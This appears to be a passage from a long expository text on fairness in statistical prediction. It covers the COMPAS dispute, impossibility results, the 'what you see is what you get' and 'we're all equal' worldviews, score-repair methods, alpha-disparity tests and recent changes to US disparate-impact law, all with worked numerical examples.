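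Neither ProPublica nor Northpointe questioned the outcome data. Every figure in their dispute came from a table that compared COMPAS ratings with recorded reoffending. Larson and colleagues describe the recorded rate as the one that "actually occurred". If police arrest black people more readily for the same offence, some of the white defendants recorded as non-reoffenders did reoffend, and both sides' figures are wrong. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that rearrest rates only approximate the true rate of reoffending. The two sides disagreed about which fairness criterion to use, but both criteria assume WYSIWYG for the outcome, so a victory for either side would not have supported that assumption.

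### Why both sides could not be satisfied

Chouldechova's equation shows why a yes-or-no rating cannot satisfy both standards when base rates differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that express a probability. They consider three requirements:

- The scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% are rearrested, and likewise for every other score.
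- People who are rearrested have the same average score in each group.
- People who are not rearrested have the same average score in each group.

Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of those who are rearrested, and y the average score of those who are not. The average score of the whole group is px + (1 − p)y. Calibration makes this average equal to p, because the scores then add up to the number of people rearrested. Rearranging gives

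p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y

The last two requirements mean that x and y must be the same for both groups. In the Broward County data, police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. The equation gives 1 − x = 3.76y for black defendants and 1 − x = 7.33y for white defendants. Both equations can hold only if y is 0 and x is 1, so the tool must predict every case perfectly. Otherwise, the three requirements are compatible only when the base rates are equal.

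Many researchers saw this as a tragic choice between two kinds of fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that it mainly shows a conflict between problematic criteria and does not fundamentally limit how fair a system can be.

### Does the conflict disappear if the groups are equal?

In their 2021 article, Friedler and colleagues claim that this impossibility result holds only under "what you see is what you get" (WYSIWYG), because error rates and calibration are both calculated as if the recorded outcome were the true one. They add that equal base rates, which remove the conflict, are one form of "we're all equal" (WAE).

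In a made-up example, groups 0 and 1 each have 100 defendants, 50 of whom will reoffend, so the "we're all equal" (WAE) assumption is true. In each group, a tool rates 40 of the 50 reoffenders and 10 of the 50 others as high-risk. The police catch all 50 reoffenders in group 1 but only 30 in group 0, and whether they catch someone doesn't depend on the tool's rating. The recorded base rates are therefore 30% in group 0 and 50% in group 1.

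| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, judged by offences | 20% | 20% |
| High-risk ratings that are right, judged by offences | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate, judged by arrests | 37% | 20% |
| High-risk ratings that are right, judged by arrests | 48% | 80% |

The tool meets both ProPublica's and Northpointe's standards when it is judged by offences, but it fails both when it is judged by arrests, and then appears biased against group 0, which the police watch less closely. This is because 16 reoffenders in that group were rated high-risk but not arrested, so the records count them as false positives.

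The conflict therefore disappears for the construct but remains for the recorded data. The proof applies to any column of yes-or-no outcomes, accurate or not, and an auditor who has only arrest records can calculate only the last two rows. Forcing the error rates on arrests to match would also make the error rates on offences unequal, as long as the tool's ratings don't affect who gets caught and the tool is better than chance.

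Friedler and colleagues also tie the theorem too closely to WYSIWYG. If the true base rates differ, the conflict also exists for the construct, however bad the records are. Equality between the groups removes the conflict, but distrusting the data doesn't imply that the groups are equal.

Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy both standards, but don't guarantee it. The philosopher Brian Hedden uses coins to argue that even a perfectly fair predictor can have unequal error rates. In a simplified version of his example, everyone in two rooms holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. In room A, ten coins have a 90% chance and ten have a 10% chance. In room B, ten have a 60% chance and ten have a 40% chance. On average, each room gets ten heads and ten tails. The best possible rule predicts heads for every coin with a chance above 50%. On average, it is wrong about one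 of the ten tails in room A and four of the ten in room B, although it applies the same cutoff to every coin.

According to Hertweck (2023), Hedden concludes that most statistical criteria are not requirements of fairness. Hertweck's *People are not coins* summarizes a reply she wrote with three colleagues, which argues that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. In Hedden's example, the coins are correctly labeled and everyone can see how they land. So Hedden's argument is about what fairness requires when the records are accurate, and it gives no reason to believe that arrest records are accurate.

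## The case for assuming equal groups ("we're all equal")

A court or college that distrusts its records can adopt the assumption that "we're all equal" (WAE). Friedler and colleagues allow this to be read as a factual claim that the groups do not differ in the construct, or as a normative claim that the decision-maker should treat them as if they did not. The factual claim could be false, so it needs evidence or argument.

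If the "we're all equal" assumption (WAE) is true, the size of a recorded gap between groups is also the size of the bias. Friedler and colleagues (2021) describe WAE as a tool for interpreting gaps this way.

### Reasons to expect equality

The same article cites extensive research on measurement bias in criminal justice, education and other fields, and concludes that assuming WYSIWYG there is not reasonable. *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, collects examples. In one American study, university staff who assessed identical applications for a laboratory manager job rated the applicant as less competent and offered a lower salary when the name was female. In another, interviewers sat further away from Black candidates, made more speech errors and ended the interviews sooner. White candidates who received the same treatment also performed worse.

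In these studies the gap comes from the assessment, since either the applications were identical or the interviewer's behaviour lowered the interviewees' performance. Wachter and colleagues also list unequal access to good schools, tutoring and help with homework, which can leave some pupils knowing less mathematics, so that their low marks are accurate. This evidence of unfairness in education therefore counts against the factual reading, at least when the construct is what pupils know now.

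Evidence that a measurement is biased also doesn't show that bias explains the whole gap. Friedler and colleagues accept that bias can add to a real difference. Suppose employers' ratings put two groups 10 points apart, and an experiment with otherwise identical applications finds that the applicant's name alone accounts for 6 of those points. WAE requires the other 4 to come from measurement bias as well.

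A defender of WAE can argue that there is no good reason to expect innate differences between groups. According to Friedler and colleagues, history and culture often define the groups in question. Nobody drew the boundaries by testing people for grit or reliability, so it would be surprising if the groups differed innately in those traits.

This argument is strongest for a college that wants to admit people based on their potential at birth, one of the admissions policies that Friedler and colleagues consider. It is weaker for a college that wants to admit people based on their ability at 18, because unequal childhoods can create differences that are not innate.

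Two equal populations can also produce unequal groups of applicants. Suppose potential has the same distribution in both groups, but everyone in group 0 applies and only the half of group 1 with the most potential does. Group 1's applicants are then stronger on average, so a college that admits both groups at the same rate holds group 1's applicants to too high a standard.

Another argument is that employers should bear the burden of proving that a gap is real before acting on it, because they choose which records to use and are usually better placed than applicants to check them. Wachter and colleagues describe a similar rule in European Union law, under which an organisation must justify a disparity once there is initial evidence that a practice disadvantages a protected group.

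Such a rule determines what to do while evidence is missing, but it doesn't make equality more likely. Someone who relies only on the rule has therefore adopted the normative reading.

### Repairing the data

Two years before the framework paper, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed a way to remove group differences from the data before a model uses them. Their repair keeps each person's rank within their group and replaces the score. For someone at rank r, it looks up the score at rank r in every group and takes the median:

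new score = median of F₀⁻¹(r) and F₁⁻¹(r)

Here F₀⁻¹(r) is the score at rank r in group 0, and F₁⁻¹(r) is the score at the same rank in group 1. With two groups, the median is the midpoint. Six made-up applicants show the effect:

| Applicant | Group | Score | Rank in group | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90 | 1 | 80 |
| B | 0 | 76 | 2 | 70 |
| C | 0 | 60 | 3 | 50 |
| D | 1 | 70 | 1 | 80 |
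| E | 1 | 64 | 2 | 70 |
| F | 1 | 40 | 3 | 50 |

If the college has two places, the original scores admit A and B, and the repaired scores admit A and D. This is the right correction if WAE is true and the test puts people in the right order within each group. The most able person in group 0 is then exactly as able as the most able person in group 1, and so on down the ranks. (The group rule at the made-up college with 600 applicants was a repair of this kind, in which every score moved by 0.1.)

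A college can also repair the scores partially, by an amount λ between 0 and 1:

partly repaired score = (1 − λ) × original score + λ × repaired score

At λ = 0.25, B has 74.5 and D has 72.5, so B keeps the place. They tie at λ = 0.375. The right value of λ depends on how much of the gap is real, which can't be determined from the scores.

Feldman and colleagues prove that the median is the target that requires the least total movement, measured by the earthmover distance. With only two groups, however, any target between the two original scores requires the same total movement, so using the midpoint is a convention. The choice of target makes no difference to a college that fills a fixed number of places, because the order of applicants stays the same. But if the college uses a pass mark of 75, the midpoint repair admits A and D, while raising group 1 to group 0's scores would admit A, B,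 D and E.

Feldman and colleagues repair each score separately, so a decision that combines several scores can still favour one group. Suppose that after repair each group has three people, with scores of 1, 2 and 3 in both mathematics and English. In group 0 people rank the same in both subjects, so the totals are 2, 4 and 6. In group 1 the English ranking is the reverse of the mathematics ranking, so everyone's total is 4. A pass mark of 5 then admits one person from group 0 and nobody from group 1.

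Feldman and colleagues tested the repair on public datasets without changing the labels. They averaged a model's accuracy on people with favourable outcomes and its accuracy on people with unfavourable outcomes. When the model predicted income, full repair by sex lowered this average from about 74% to 72%. When it predicted credit risk, full repair by age lowered the average from about 72% to 50%, no better than chance. They point out that the labels may themselves be faulty. The lost accuracy could therefore have come from real information about borrowers or from repeating old discrimination.

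### Criteria that keep the recorded gap

A perfect predictor of the labels always satisfies equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues counted this in the criterion's favour, but Wachter and colleagues treat it as a warning. They call a fairness criterion *bias preserving* if a perfect predictor is guaranteed to satisfy it, and *bias transforming* if not. Of 20 criteria in a 2018 review, they classify 13 as bias preserving, including equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration. Demographic parity is bias transforming.

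Wachter and colleagues use England's 2020 school-leaving grades to introduce the problem. When the pandemic prevented exams that year, the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to assign grades that matched each school's past results. A strong pupil at a school with a weak record could not receive a top grade if earlier pupils there had not earned one. Black, Asian and minority ethnic pupils were more likely to lose marks this way. After public protests, the authorities raised marks to match teachers' predictions. Wachter and colleagues argue that the algorithm worked as its designers intended, because it reproduced schools' past results.

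Texas's Top 10% Rule, as Feldman and colleagues describe it, admits the top tenth of every high school class to the University of Texas. The rule gives the same class rank the same value at every school. Ofqual used similar data but assumed that past differences between schools would continue.

Bias-transforming criteria don't all assume equal groups. A lender could apply demographic parity only among people with similar salaries, which would leave any gap that comes from salary. Wachter and colleagues also warn against enforcing demographic parity blindly in lending. If discrimination has lowered a group's wages, more of its members may be unable to repay, and equal approval rates could push some of them into bankruptcy. They thus accept that groups can differ in their present ability to repay. Their argument supports asking for a reason before preserving a recorded gap, which is a weaker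 position than assuming the gap is false.

One practical advantage of demographic parity is that anyone with the decisions can check it immediately, without waiting for outcomes that a lender may never see.

### Constructs on which groups differ

WAE is plainly false for some constructs. Men are physically stronger than women on average, and in the survey that Corbett-Davies and colleagues used, diabetes was more common among Asian Americans than White Americans. A defender can reply that WAE applies only to a particular construct and particular groups, and that they can give it up wherever a trustworthy measurement shows a difference. Strength and blood sugar can be measured without relying on the opinion of a teacher, interviewer or police officer.

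The reply answers the counterexamples to WAE but weakens the argument from innate equality. Diet, age and income can affect how common diabetes is, so two groups with no innate difference may still have different rates. The same could be true of exam performance. Someone who assumes that groups are equal in a present ability must also explain why unequal circumstances have not affected it.

Another objection is that the repair is unfair to individuals, because applicant B scored 76 and lost a place to D, who scored 70. This objection holds only if the scores are accurate, which is the point in dispute, as it was with the two rules at the larger made-up college.

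Part of the objection holds even if the groups are equal. D gains 10 points for being first in group 1, whatever obstacles D personally faced. If D went to an expensive school and the test measured D accurately, the extra points don't correct any error. Feldman and colleagues allow the repair to group people by something other than a protected characteristic, such as the school they attended, as Texas does. If schools distort the scores, this would target the obstacle more directly. But it would assume that the schools are equal instead of the original groups, which is false if some schools select their pupils by ability.

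### Disparate impact in United States law

American law has treated gaps between groups as suspicious without requiring anyone to believe that the groups are equal. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court stopped a company from hiring on the basis of intelligence tests and high school diplomas, which correlated strongly with race. The principle that a company could break the law without explicitly using race became the doctrine of disparate impact. An employer whose hiring rates fall short of the four-fifths rule can still defend the practice as a business necessity.

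In their 2021 article, Friedler and colleagues say that the four-fifths rule assumes WAE. This claim is too strong, because the business necessity defence lets an employer keep a gap it can justify. The rule is more like the burden-of-proof argument, since a large gap obliges the employer to explain it.

Feldman and colleagues connect the rule to how easily someone could guess an applicant's group. A company that selects 40% of a minority group and 50% of the majority is exactly at the four-fifths limit. Suppose an outsider guesses that everyone selected belongs to the majority and everyone rejected to the minority. The guess is wrong for 40% of the minority and 50% of the majority, an average error of 45%. In general, if the company selects a share b of the minority, the average error at the limit is

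1/2 − b/8

If no method can guess people's groups from their data with an error this low, no selection rule based on those data can violate the four-fifths rule at that selection rate. An auditor can check this without seeing the company's algorithm. Fully repairing a single score raises the error to 50%.

Employers who act on a gap face a different legal risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because of their disparate impact. The Supreme Court found this to be disparate treatment, meaning intentional discrimination, against the majority group. Feldman and colleagues see a circularity here that any repair must address. Their own method changes people's scores according to their group, so it could face the same charge.

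Since 2025 the federal government has been ending its use of disparate impact. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 made it national policy to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" as far as possible, according to Financial Services Perspectives. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers programmes receiving federal money. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program reports that the department did this without public comment. The Interior and Transportation departments followed, according to the National Law Review. The health department did the same on 24 July 2026, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

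In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also announced in April 2026 that it would stop using disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 90 days after publication.

The most direct challenge to the four-fifths rule came from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) on 9 June 2026. The office advised the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that the commission's guidelines on employee selection, the source of the rule, rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the act's employment section. HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) explains that, in the office's view, a disparity may serve as evidence of intentional discrimination but cannot create liability by itself.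 National Law Review reports that the opinion also requires people who bring a claim to prove that the employment practice is unreasonable and that it caused the disparity.

This reverses the burden-of-proof argument for WAE, but it is not evidence against the factual claim that the groups are equal. The opinion's reasoning is about employers' intentions and the pressure on them to consider race. The constitutional objection would be the same even if the groups were equal and an employer's test were badly biased.

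The EEOC projects in its regulatory agenda that it will rescind its interpretation of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review. Other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. A July proposal by the EEOC (2026) would also end the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports on workforce make-up, which would make gaps harder to notice.

Title VII is still in force. Private claims and claims under state law remain available, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), so an employer whose selection rates differ widely by group can be sued.

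## Which test follows from which assumption, and the views in between

A college or employer that has chosen an assumption about its records still has to choose a test for its model. Friedler and colleagues matched WYSIWYG and WAE with broad kinds of decision rule, but an auditor usually runs a specific test, such as demographic parity or equalized odds. Yeom and Tschantz (2021), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, work out which test suits which assumption. This is the published version of their 2018 manuscript *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*. It keeps the main results and adds an analysis of calibration, a section on limitations and a reply to Binns.

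Both versions use the exact forms of the assumptions (Y' independent of Z for WAE, and Y' = Y for WYSIWYG).

### A standard for matching tests to assumptions

The *output disparity* of a model is the distance between the predictions it gives to the two groups. For yes-or-no predictions, this is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable predictions. If a model predicts success for 56% of group 0 and 44% of group 1, its output disparity is 12 percentage points. For predictions with more than two values, Yeom and Tschantz use the total variation distance, which adds up the differences between the groups' shares at each value and halves the sum:

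d(Ŷ₀, Ŷ₁) = ½ Σ |Pr[Ŷ = ŷ | Z = 0] − Pr[Ŷ = ŷ | Z = 1]|

A model has *disparity amplification* if its output disparity is larger than the same distance calculated for the construct:

d(Ŷ₀, Ŷ₁) > d(Y'₀, Y'₁)

The idea is that a gap in predictions needs a justification, and a gap of the same size in the true attribute provides one.

*Construct accuracy* is the share of correct predictions about the construct, averaged over the two groups:

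½ (Pr[Ŷ = Y' | Z = 0] + Pr[Ŷ = Y' | Z = 1])

Suppose 900 applicants come from group 0 and 100 from group 1, and a model classifies everyone in group 0 correctly but only half of group 1. Its ordinary accuracy is 95%, which hides the poor performance in the smaller group. Its construct accuracy is 75%. A model is *construct optimal* if its construct accuracy is 100%.

Nobody can normally calculate either quantity, because both contain Y'. Yeom and Tschantz use them as theoretical tools. They say that a worldview *motivates* a test if two statements are true whenever the worldview is:

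1. Every model that passes the test is free of disparity amplification.
2. Every construct-optimal model passes the test.

A test that fails the first condition is too lenient, and one that fails the second is too strict.

### Equal groups and demographic parity

Demographic parity always meets the first condition, because an output disparity of zero can't exceed the true disparity. It also meets the second condition under WAE, because the construct is then equally common in both groups, so a perfect predictor of it makes favourable predictions at equal rates. WAE therefore motivates demographic parity. Under WAE, demographic parity is also the only way to avoid disparity amplification, because the true disparity is zero and any output disparity would exceed it.

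If WAE is false, the second condition fails. Yeom and Tschantz prove that the construct accuracy of a model with demographic parity is then at most

1 − ½ × true gap

With true success rates of 60% and 40%, accuracy is at most 1 − ½ × 0.2, or 90%. If each group has 100 applicants and the model predicts success for 60 in each, it can be right about everyone in group 0, but in group 1 it must predict success for at least 20 people who will fail. Its accuracy in group 1 is therefore at most 80%, and the average across both groups is at most 90%.

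If the model instead predicts success for 50 people in each group, it makes at least 10 mistakes in each, so average accuracy is again at most 90%. The same limit applies to any common rate between 40% and 60%. The theorem therefore gives the minimum number of mistakes under demographic parity, but not which group they affect. At 60%, the only unavoidable mistakes are 20 people in group 1 who are wrongly predicted to succeed, while at 40% they are 20 people in group 0 who are wrongly predicted to fail.

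The 90% is the highest accuracy possible for a model with perfect information. A real model that is correct for 80% of people is already below that limit, and the theorem doesn't show how much accuracy it would lose.

### Accurate records and equalized odds

Under equalized odds, the shares t and f of people with and without the outcome who get favourable predictions are the same in both groups, so the gap in predictions is

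output disparity = |t − f| × gap in recorded base rates

Since t and f are both between 0 and 1, the gap in predictions can't exceed the recorded gap. If WYSIWYG is true, the recorded gap is the true gap, so there is no disparity amplification. A perfect predictor has t = 1 and f = 0, which satisfies equalized odds. WYSIWYG therefore motivates equalized odds.

At the college that once admitted all 200 of its applicants, t is 0.8, f is 0.2 and the recorded gap is 20 points. The gap in predictions is therefore (0.8 − 0.2) × 20, or 12 points. If the register is accurate, the model's predictions understate a real gap.

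If 20 of the 60 recorded non-graduates in group 1 actually finished elsewhere, the groups are equally successful. The same 12 points are then disparity amplification, although the model still passes the test. The second condition fails too. A perfect predictor of success would make favourable predictions for those 20 students, so its recorded false positive rate would be 33% in group 1 and zero in group 0, and an auditor who relied on the register would reject it.

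### Predictive parity permits an almost maximal gap

Predictive parity fails the first condition under either worldview. Let a be the share of people with the outcome among those with favourable predictions, and b the share among those with unfavourable ones. Predictive parity requires a and b to be the same in both groups, which gives

output disparity = gap in recorded base rates / |a − b|

Dividing by a number between 0 and 1 can only enlarge the gap, so predictive parity sets a minimum for the output disparity, whereas equalized odds sets a maximum.

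Yeom and Tschantz prove that the output disparity can be arbitrarily close to 100 points, using a model that almost always predicts a person's group. With recorded graduation rates of 60% and 40%, such a model could make favourable predictions for 99% of group 0 and 1% of group 1. If, in each group, about 60.2% of those with favourable predictions graduate and about 39.8% of the others do, the overall rates match the recorded ones and the model passes the test with a gap of 98 points.

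### Calibration and the cut-off

Calibration is stricter, because each score must also be the correct probability. Binns had paired calibration with WYSIWYG, reasoning that if calibrated scores describe applicants accurately, nobody does worse than a less qualified applicant. Yeom and Tschantz agree that under WYSIWYG, calibration makes the gap between the groups' average scores equal to the true gap, but they object that a cut-off can undo this.

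In a numerical version of their example, each of two groups has 1,000 people, 500 of whom will succeed, and the records are accurate. The model gives everyone in group 0 a score of 50%. In group 1, it identifies 20 people who will fail and gives them a score of zero. The other 980 receive 51%, which is correct because 500 of them succeed. The scores are calibrated, and both groups have the same average score. But if a college admits everyone with a score above 50.5%, it admits nobody from group 0 and 98% of group 1.

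This weakens the claim that calibration protects groups, but the result depends mostly on the cut-off. With the single random cut-off that Wu and colleagues propose, the college would admit half of each group on average. The causal analysis in *Mind the Gap* (2024) also separates prediction from decision-making. Under suitable causal assumptions, it splits the disparity in a predictor into a part inherited from the true outcome and a part that the optimization procedure adds.

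### Can someone reject the starting criterion?

All of these results assume that disparity amplification should be avoided. Someone who defends calibrated scores and a single cut-off can reject that assumption, and the diabetes survey gives them a good example. Diabetes rates among Asian and White Americans differed by 2 percentage points, but testing everyone with a risk above 1.5% produced a 12-point gap in testing rates. If having diabetes is the construct, the rule amplifies the disparity sixfold, yet it tests exactly the people who benefit from a test.

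Yeom and Tschantz could reply that their definition doesn't apply, because offering someone a blood test isn't the same as predicting that they have diabetes. But their objection to calibration also depends on what happens when a college turns scores into admissions decisions, so it fails if the definition doesn't cover decisions made with a cut-off.

Their second, more general definition offers a better reply. It covers constructs that are numbers, and says that a yes-or-no model amplifies disparity if

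output disparity > ρ × earthmover distance between the groups in Y'

Here ρ is the steepest rate at which the chance of a favourable prediction rises with Y'. A sharp cut-off makes ρ infinite, so nothing would count as amplification. To avoid this, Yeom and Tschantz suggest replacing each value of the construct with the chance of a favourable prediction at that value, which makes ρ equal to 1.

If the construct is a person's risk of diabetes instead of the disease itself, every risk above 1.5% becomes 1 and every other risk becomes 0. The groups then differ by 12 points in both the transformed construct and testing, so there is no amplification. Whether the same tests count as amplification therefore depends on whether the construct is the disease or the risk of it.

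A different criterion can also reverse the ranking of the tests. The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed *base rate tracking*, which requires the gap between groups' average scores to match the gap between their base rates. It treats shrinking a real gap as just as much a fault as enlarging it. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) shows that base rate tracking is strictly weaker than calibration, so every calibrated score satisfies it. The paper also proves that base rate tracking is incompatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. Under equalized odds, the gap in average scores equals the gap in base rates multiplied by a factor that reaches 1 only for a perfect predictor.

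*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) objects that base rate tracking may be only a claim about groups, which has less moral weight than a claim about how a system treats individuals. The same objection applies to disparity amplification.

Yeom and Tschantz do not claim that avoiding amplification is always required. They accept that enlarging a gap may be fair when it benefits an oppressed group and the aim is to correct a historical wrong. They also leave open whether some other criterion and worldview would together motivate predictive parity or calibration.

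### Equal rates with the wrong people

A model can avoid disparity amplification and still be useless to one group. Yeom and Tschantz imagine two groups, in each of which half of the people have the desired attribute. Their model predicts the exclusive or (XOR) of the attribute and the group, so it is right about everyone in group 0 and wrong about everyone in group 1, where people with the attribute get unfavourable predictions and people without it get favourable ones. With 100 people in each group, the model makes 50 favourable predictions in each, so it passes demographic parity, and WAE is true.

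Equalizing the overall error rate does not prevent amplification either. A model that makes favourable predictions for everyone in one of these groups and nobody in the other is wrong about half of the people in each, so its error rates are equal even though its output disparity is 100 points.

Yeom and Tschantz suggest that an auditor could compare the gap in error rates with a gap in the construct that would justify it, but they don't know which gap to use. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) addresses a similar question with a criterion that weighs gaps in error rates against differences in base rates.

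### When part of the gap is real

Yeom and Tschantz consider it unlikely that either WAE or WYSIWYG holds in practice. They therefore propose the *α-hybrid worldview*, in which a fraction α of the recorded gap is real:

d(Y'₀, Y'₁) = α × d(Y₀, Y₁)

The matching test, the *α-disparity test*, limits the gap in predictions to the same fraction:

d(Ŷ₀, Ŷ₁) ≤ α × d(Y₀, Y₁)

The α-hybrid worldview motivates a test that allows a model's gap to be no larger than the true gap. If the recorded gap is 30 points and α is 0.5, the true gap is 15 points, so a model passes if its gap is at most 15 points. A perfect predictor has a gap of exactly 15 points and therefore passes.

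At α = 0 the worldview is WAE and the test is demographic parity. WYSIWYG implies that α = 1, but α = 1 only means that the recorded gap between the groups has the right size. If a register omitted 10 graduates from each group and wrongly listed 10 others in each, α could still be 1.

The test at α = 1 is also more lenient than equalized odds, because it passes every model that satisfies equalized odds and some that don't. Both tests meet both conditions under WYSIWYG, so assuming that the records are accurate is not enough to show that equalized odds is the right test. Yeom and Tschantz see a trade-off between the two, since equalized odds gives a stronger guarantee while the α = 1 test allows models that are more useful.

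Choosing the wrong α has different consequences in each direction. If the test uses a smaller value, α′, the construct accuracy is at most

1 − ½ × (α − α′) × recorded gap

The table shows what happens when the recorded gap is 30 points and the correct α is 0.5.

| α used in the test | Largest gap allowed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | Accuracy is at most 92.5% |
| 0.2 | 6 points | Accuracy is at most 95.5% |
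| 0.5 | 15 points | No forced loss and no amplification |
| 0.8 | 24 points | Up to 9 points of amplification |
| 1 | 30 points | Up to 15 points of amplification |

Setting the value too low makes perfect accuracy impossible, while setting it too high allows amplification but doesn't guarantee it, because a particular model may still stay below the true gap. Simulations with known label errors could show how often real models stay below it.

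### What α cannot describe

The value of α has to come from outside the data, because its definition includes the true gap. A recorded gap of 30 points is compatible with every α from 0 to 1. Yeom and Tschantz want people to set α through "social research and public dialogue". Research could estimate how much of a gap comes from measurement, but public dialogue could at most decide how a college should act while the answer is unknown.

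Another limit is that the gaps are measured without a sign, so they don't show which group has the higher rate. Suppose the records show success rates of 60% in group 0 and 30% in group 1, while the true rates are 35% and 50%, a gap of 15 points in group 1's favour. Under the α-hybrid worldview, α is 0.5, just as it would be if the true gap were 15 points in group 0's favour. A model that predicts success for 55% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 therefore passes the test and has no disparity amplification, even though it favours group 0, whose true success rate is lower.

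α also can't describe a true gap larger than the recorded one, because it can't exceed 1. The true gap may have been larger in the hospital programme that Corbett-Davies and colleagues studied. Black patients incurred high costs more often than White patients and were sicker than even those costs suggested, so the gap in illness was probably larger than the gap in cost. Even at α = 1, a test based on cost would limit the gap in enrolment to the gap in cost, and could reject a model that identified the sickest patients perfectly.

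For two groups and yes-or-no outcomes, keeping the sign of each gap and allowing any value of α would solve both problems. An auditor would then check that the gap in predictions lies between zero and the estimated true gap. For constructs measured as numbers, however, Yeom and Tschantz found no α-disparity test that an auditor can calculate from the records, because the limit would depend on ρ, which contains Y'.

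### Moving scores part of the way

The α-disparity test checks a model but doesn't change it. Yeom and Tschantz chose this design because they think a failed test is a reason to investigate, and that forcing a model to pass would treat the symptom rather than the cause. In *Matching Code and Law*, Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann instead use an algorithm that changes people's scores, with a parameter θ controlling how much. The scale of θ is the reverse of α's, with WYSIWYG at 0 and WAE at 1.

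The algorithm first finds the *barycentre*, a distribution of scores between those of the groups that has the smallest total squared distance from them, weighted by group size. It then moves each person's score a fraction θ of the way towards the score at the same rank in the barycentre. The partial repair of Feldman and colleagues is similar but uses a median instead. The newer method also handles several scores at once and allows a different θ for each group. A lender that found stronger bias against black men than against black women or white men could give black men a higher θ.

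Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann illustrate the method with a college that admits the top half of its applicants. Scores run from 0 to 0.5 in group A and from 0.5 to 1 in group B, so under the original ranking the college admits all of group B and nobody from group A. At θ = 1, both groups have scores from 0.25 to 0.75, and the college admits half of each. If scores are spread evenly within each group, the college admits 25% of group A and 75% of group B at θ = 0.5, and would need a θ of about 0.89 to meet the four-fifths rule.

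A college that believes half of its recorded gap in scores is real can set θ to 0.5 to halve that gap, but this won't always halve the gap in admissions. At the made-up college with 600 applicants, a cut-off of 0.6 admits two-thirds of group 0 and one-third of group 1. Setting θ to 0.5 changes the scores in group 0 to 0.45, 0.65 and 0.85, and those in group 1 to 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75, so the college still admits the same people.

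Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann found a similar effect in an experiment with 100,000 simulated credit scores. They measured how far down the ranking a lender would have to go before each group's share of the people selected reached four-fifths of its share of the population. For the most disadvantaged of six groups, this was rank 95,000 with the original scores and still rank 93,000 at θ = 0.5.

A standard measure of ranking quality fell by at most 3.9% at θ = 0.5 and 10.1% at θ = 1. This measure treats the original ranking as correct, so if the scores were biased, some of the apparent loss would come from correcting errors.

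The method also works poorly for small groups, and if a usually disadvantaged group scores above the barycentre one year, a high θ lowers its scores.

Zehlike, Hacker and Wiedemann recommend a low θ when the scores are probably accurate and a high one when they are probably biased. They also suggest a higher θ for decisions that shape people's futures, such as college admissions, and a lower one for decisions that reward past performance. This second recommendation doesn't depend on whether the scores are accurate, so θ, unlike α, combines a belief about measurement with a judgement about what the decision is for. Someone who knows only that a college chose θ = 0.7 therefore can't tell how biased the college thinks the scores are.

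*Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues, 2022) blends fairness criteria instead of worldviews. It lets a decision-maker choose any weighted mixture of calibration and the two conditions on average scores, the three requirements that Kleinberg and colleagues proved incompatible when base rates differ. All three assume the recorded outcome is correct, so no mixture of them accounts for errors in the records. A court that suspected its arrest data would have to correct the label before choosing the weights.

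## The view that the construct itself must be defined and tested

A court that wants to correct its arrest data must first decide what the data should have recorded. WYSIWYG and WAE are both assumptions about a construct that nobody has defined in detail. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach propose that designers define the construct, write down how they think it produces the data, and test that account before anyone uses the results. They argue that many of the harms that fairness researchers study come from a mismatch between a construct and the way a system measures it.

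### Writing down a measurement model

Their simplest measurement model is for height:

reading = true height + error

If the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. The errors on dating websites don't, because men and women both overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Averaging more profiles would not remove this difference.

The made-up college's test can have a model of the same kind, where Z is the applicant's group (0 or 1) and b is the amount that the test takes off everyone in group 1:

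recorded score = ability − b × Z + error

WYSIWYG sets both b and the error to zero. WAE leaves b open but requires ability to have the same distribution in both groups, so if the recorded gap is 0.2, b must be 0.2. Each worldview is a special case of the model, and so is any position in between. The scores alone can't determine b, but writing it down means that someone has to justify a specific number rather than a general attitude towards the data.

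Even a quantity as familiar as monthly income needs a model of its errors. The British benefits system Universal Credit added up the wages paid into a claimant's account over monthly periods counted from the date the person applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could have both payments counted in one period, appear to earn £2,000 a month, and receive too little in May.

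### Testing a measure of teachers

Many American school districts use *value-added models*, which estimate how much a teacher contributes to pupils' progress. One widely used system, EVAAS, comes from the software company SAS. In one of its models, a pupil's test score is the district average plus the effects of the pupil's present and past teachers, each weighted by their share of the teaching. If the average is 70 and the weighted effects are +4 for this year's teacher and −1 for last year's, the expected score is 73. The model estimates these effects from pupils' scores, and treats every teacher as average until the evidence shows otherwise.

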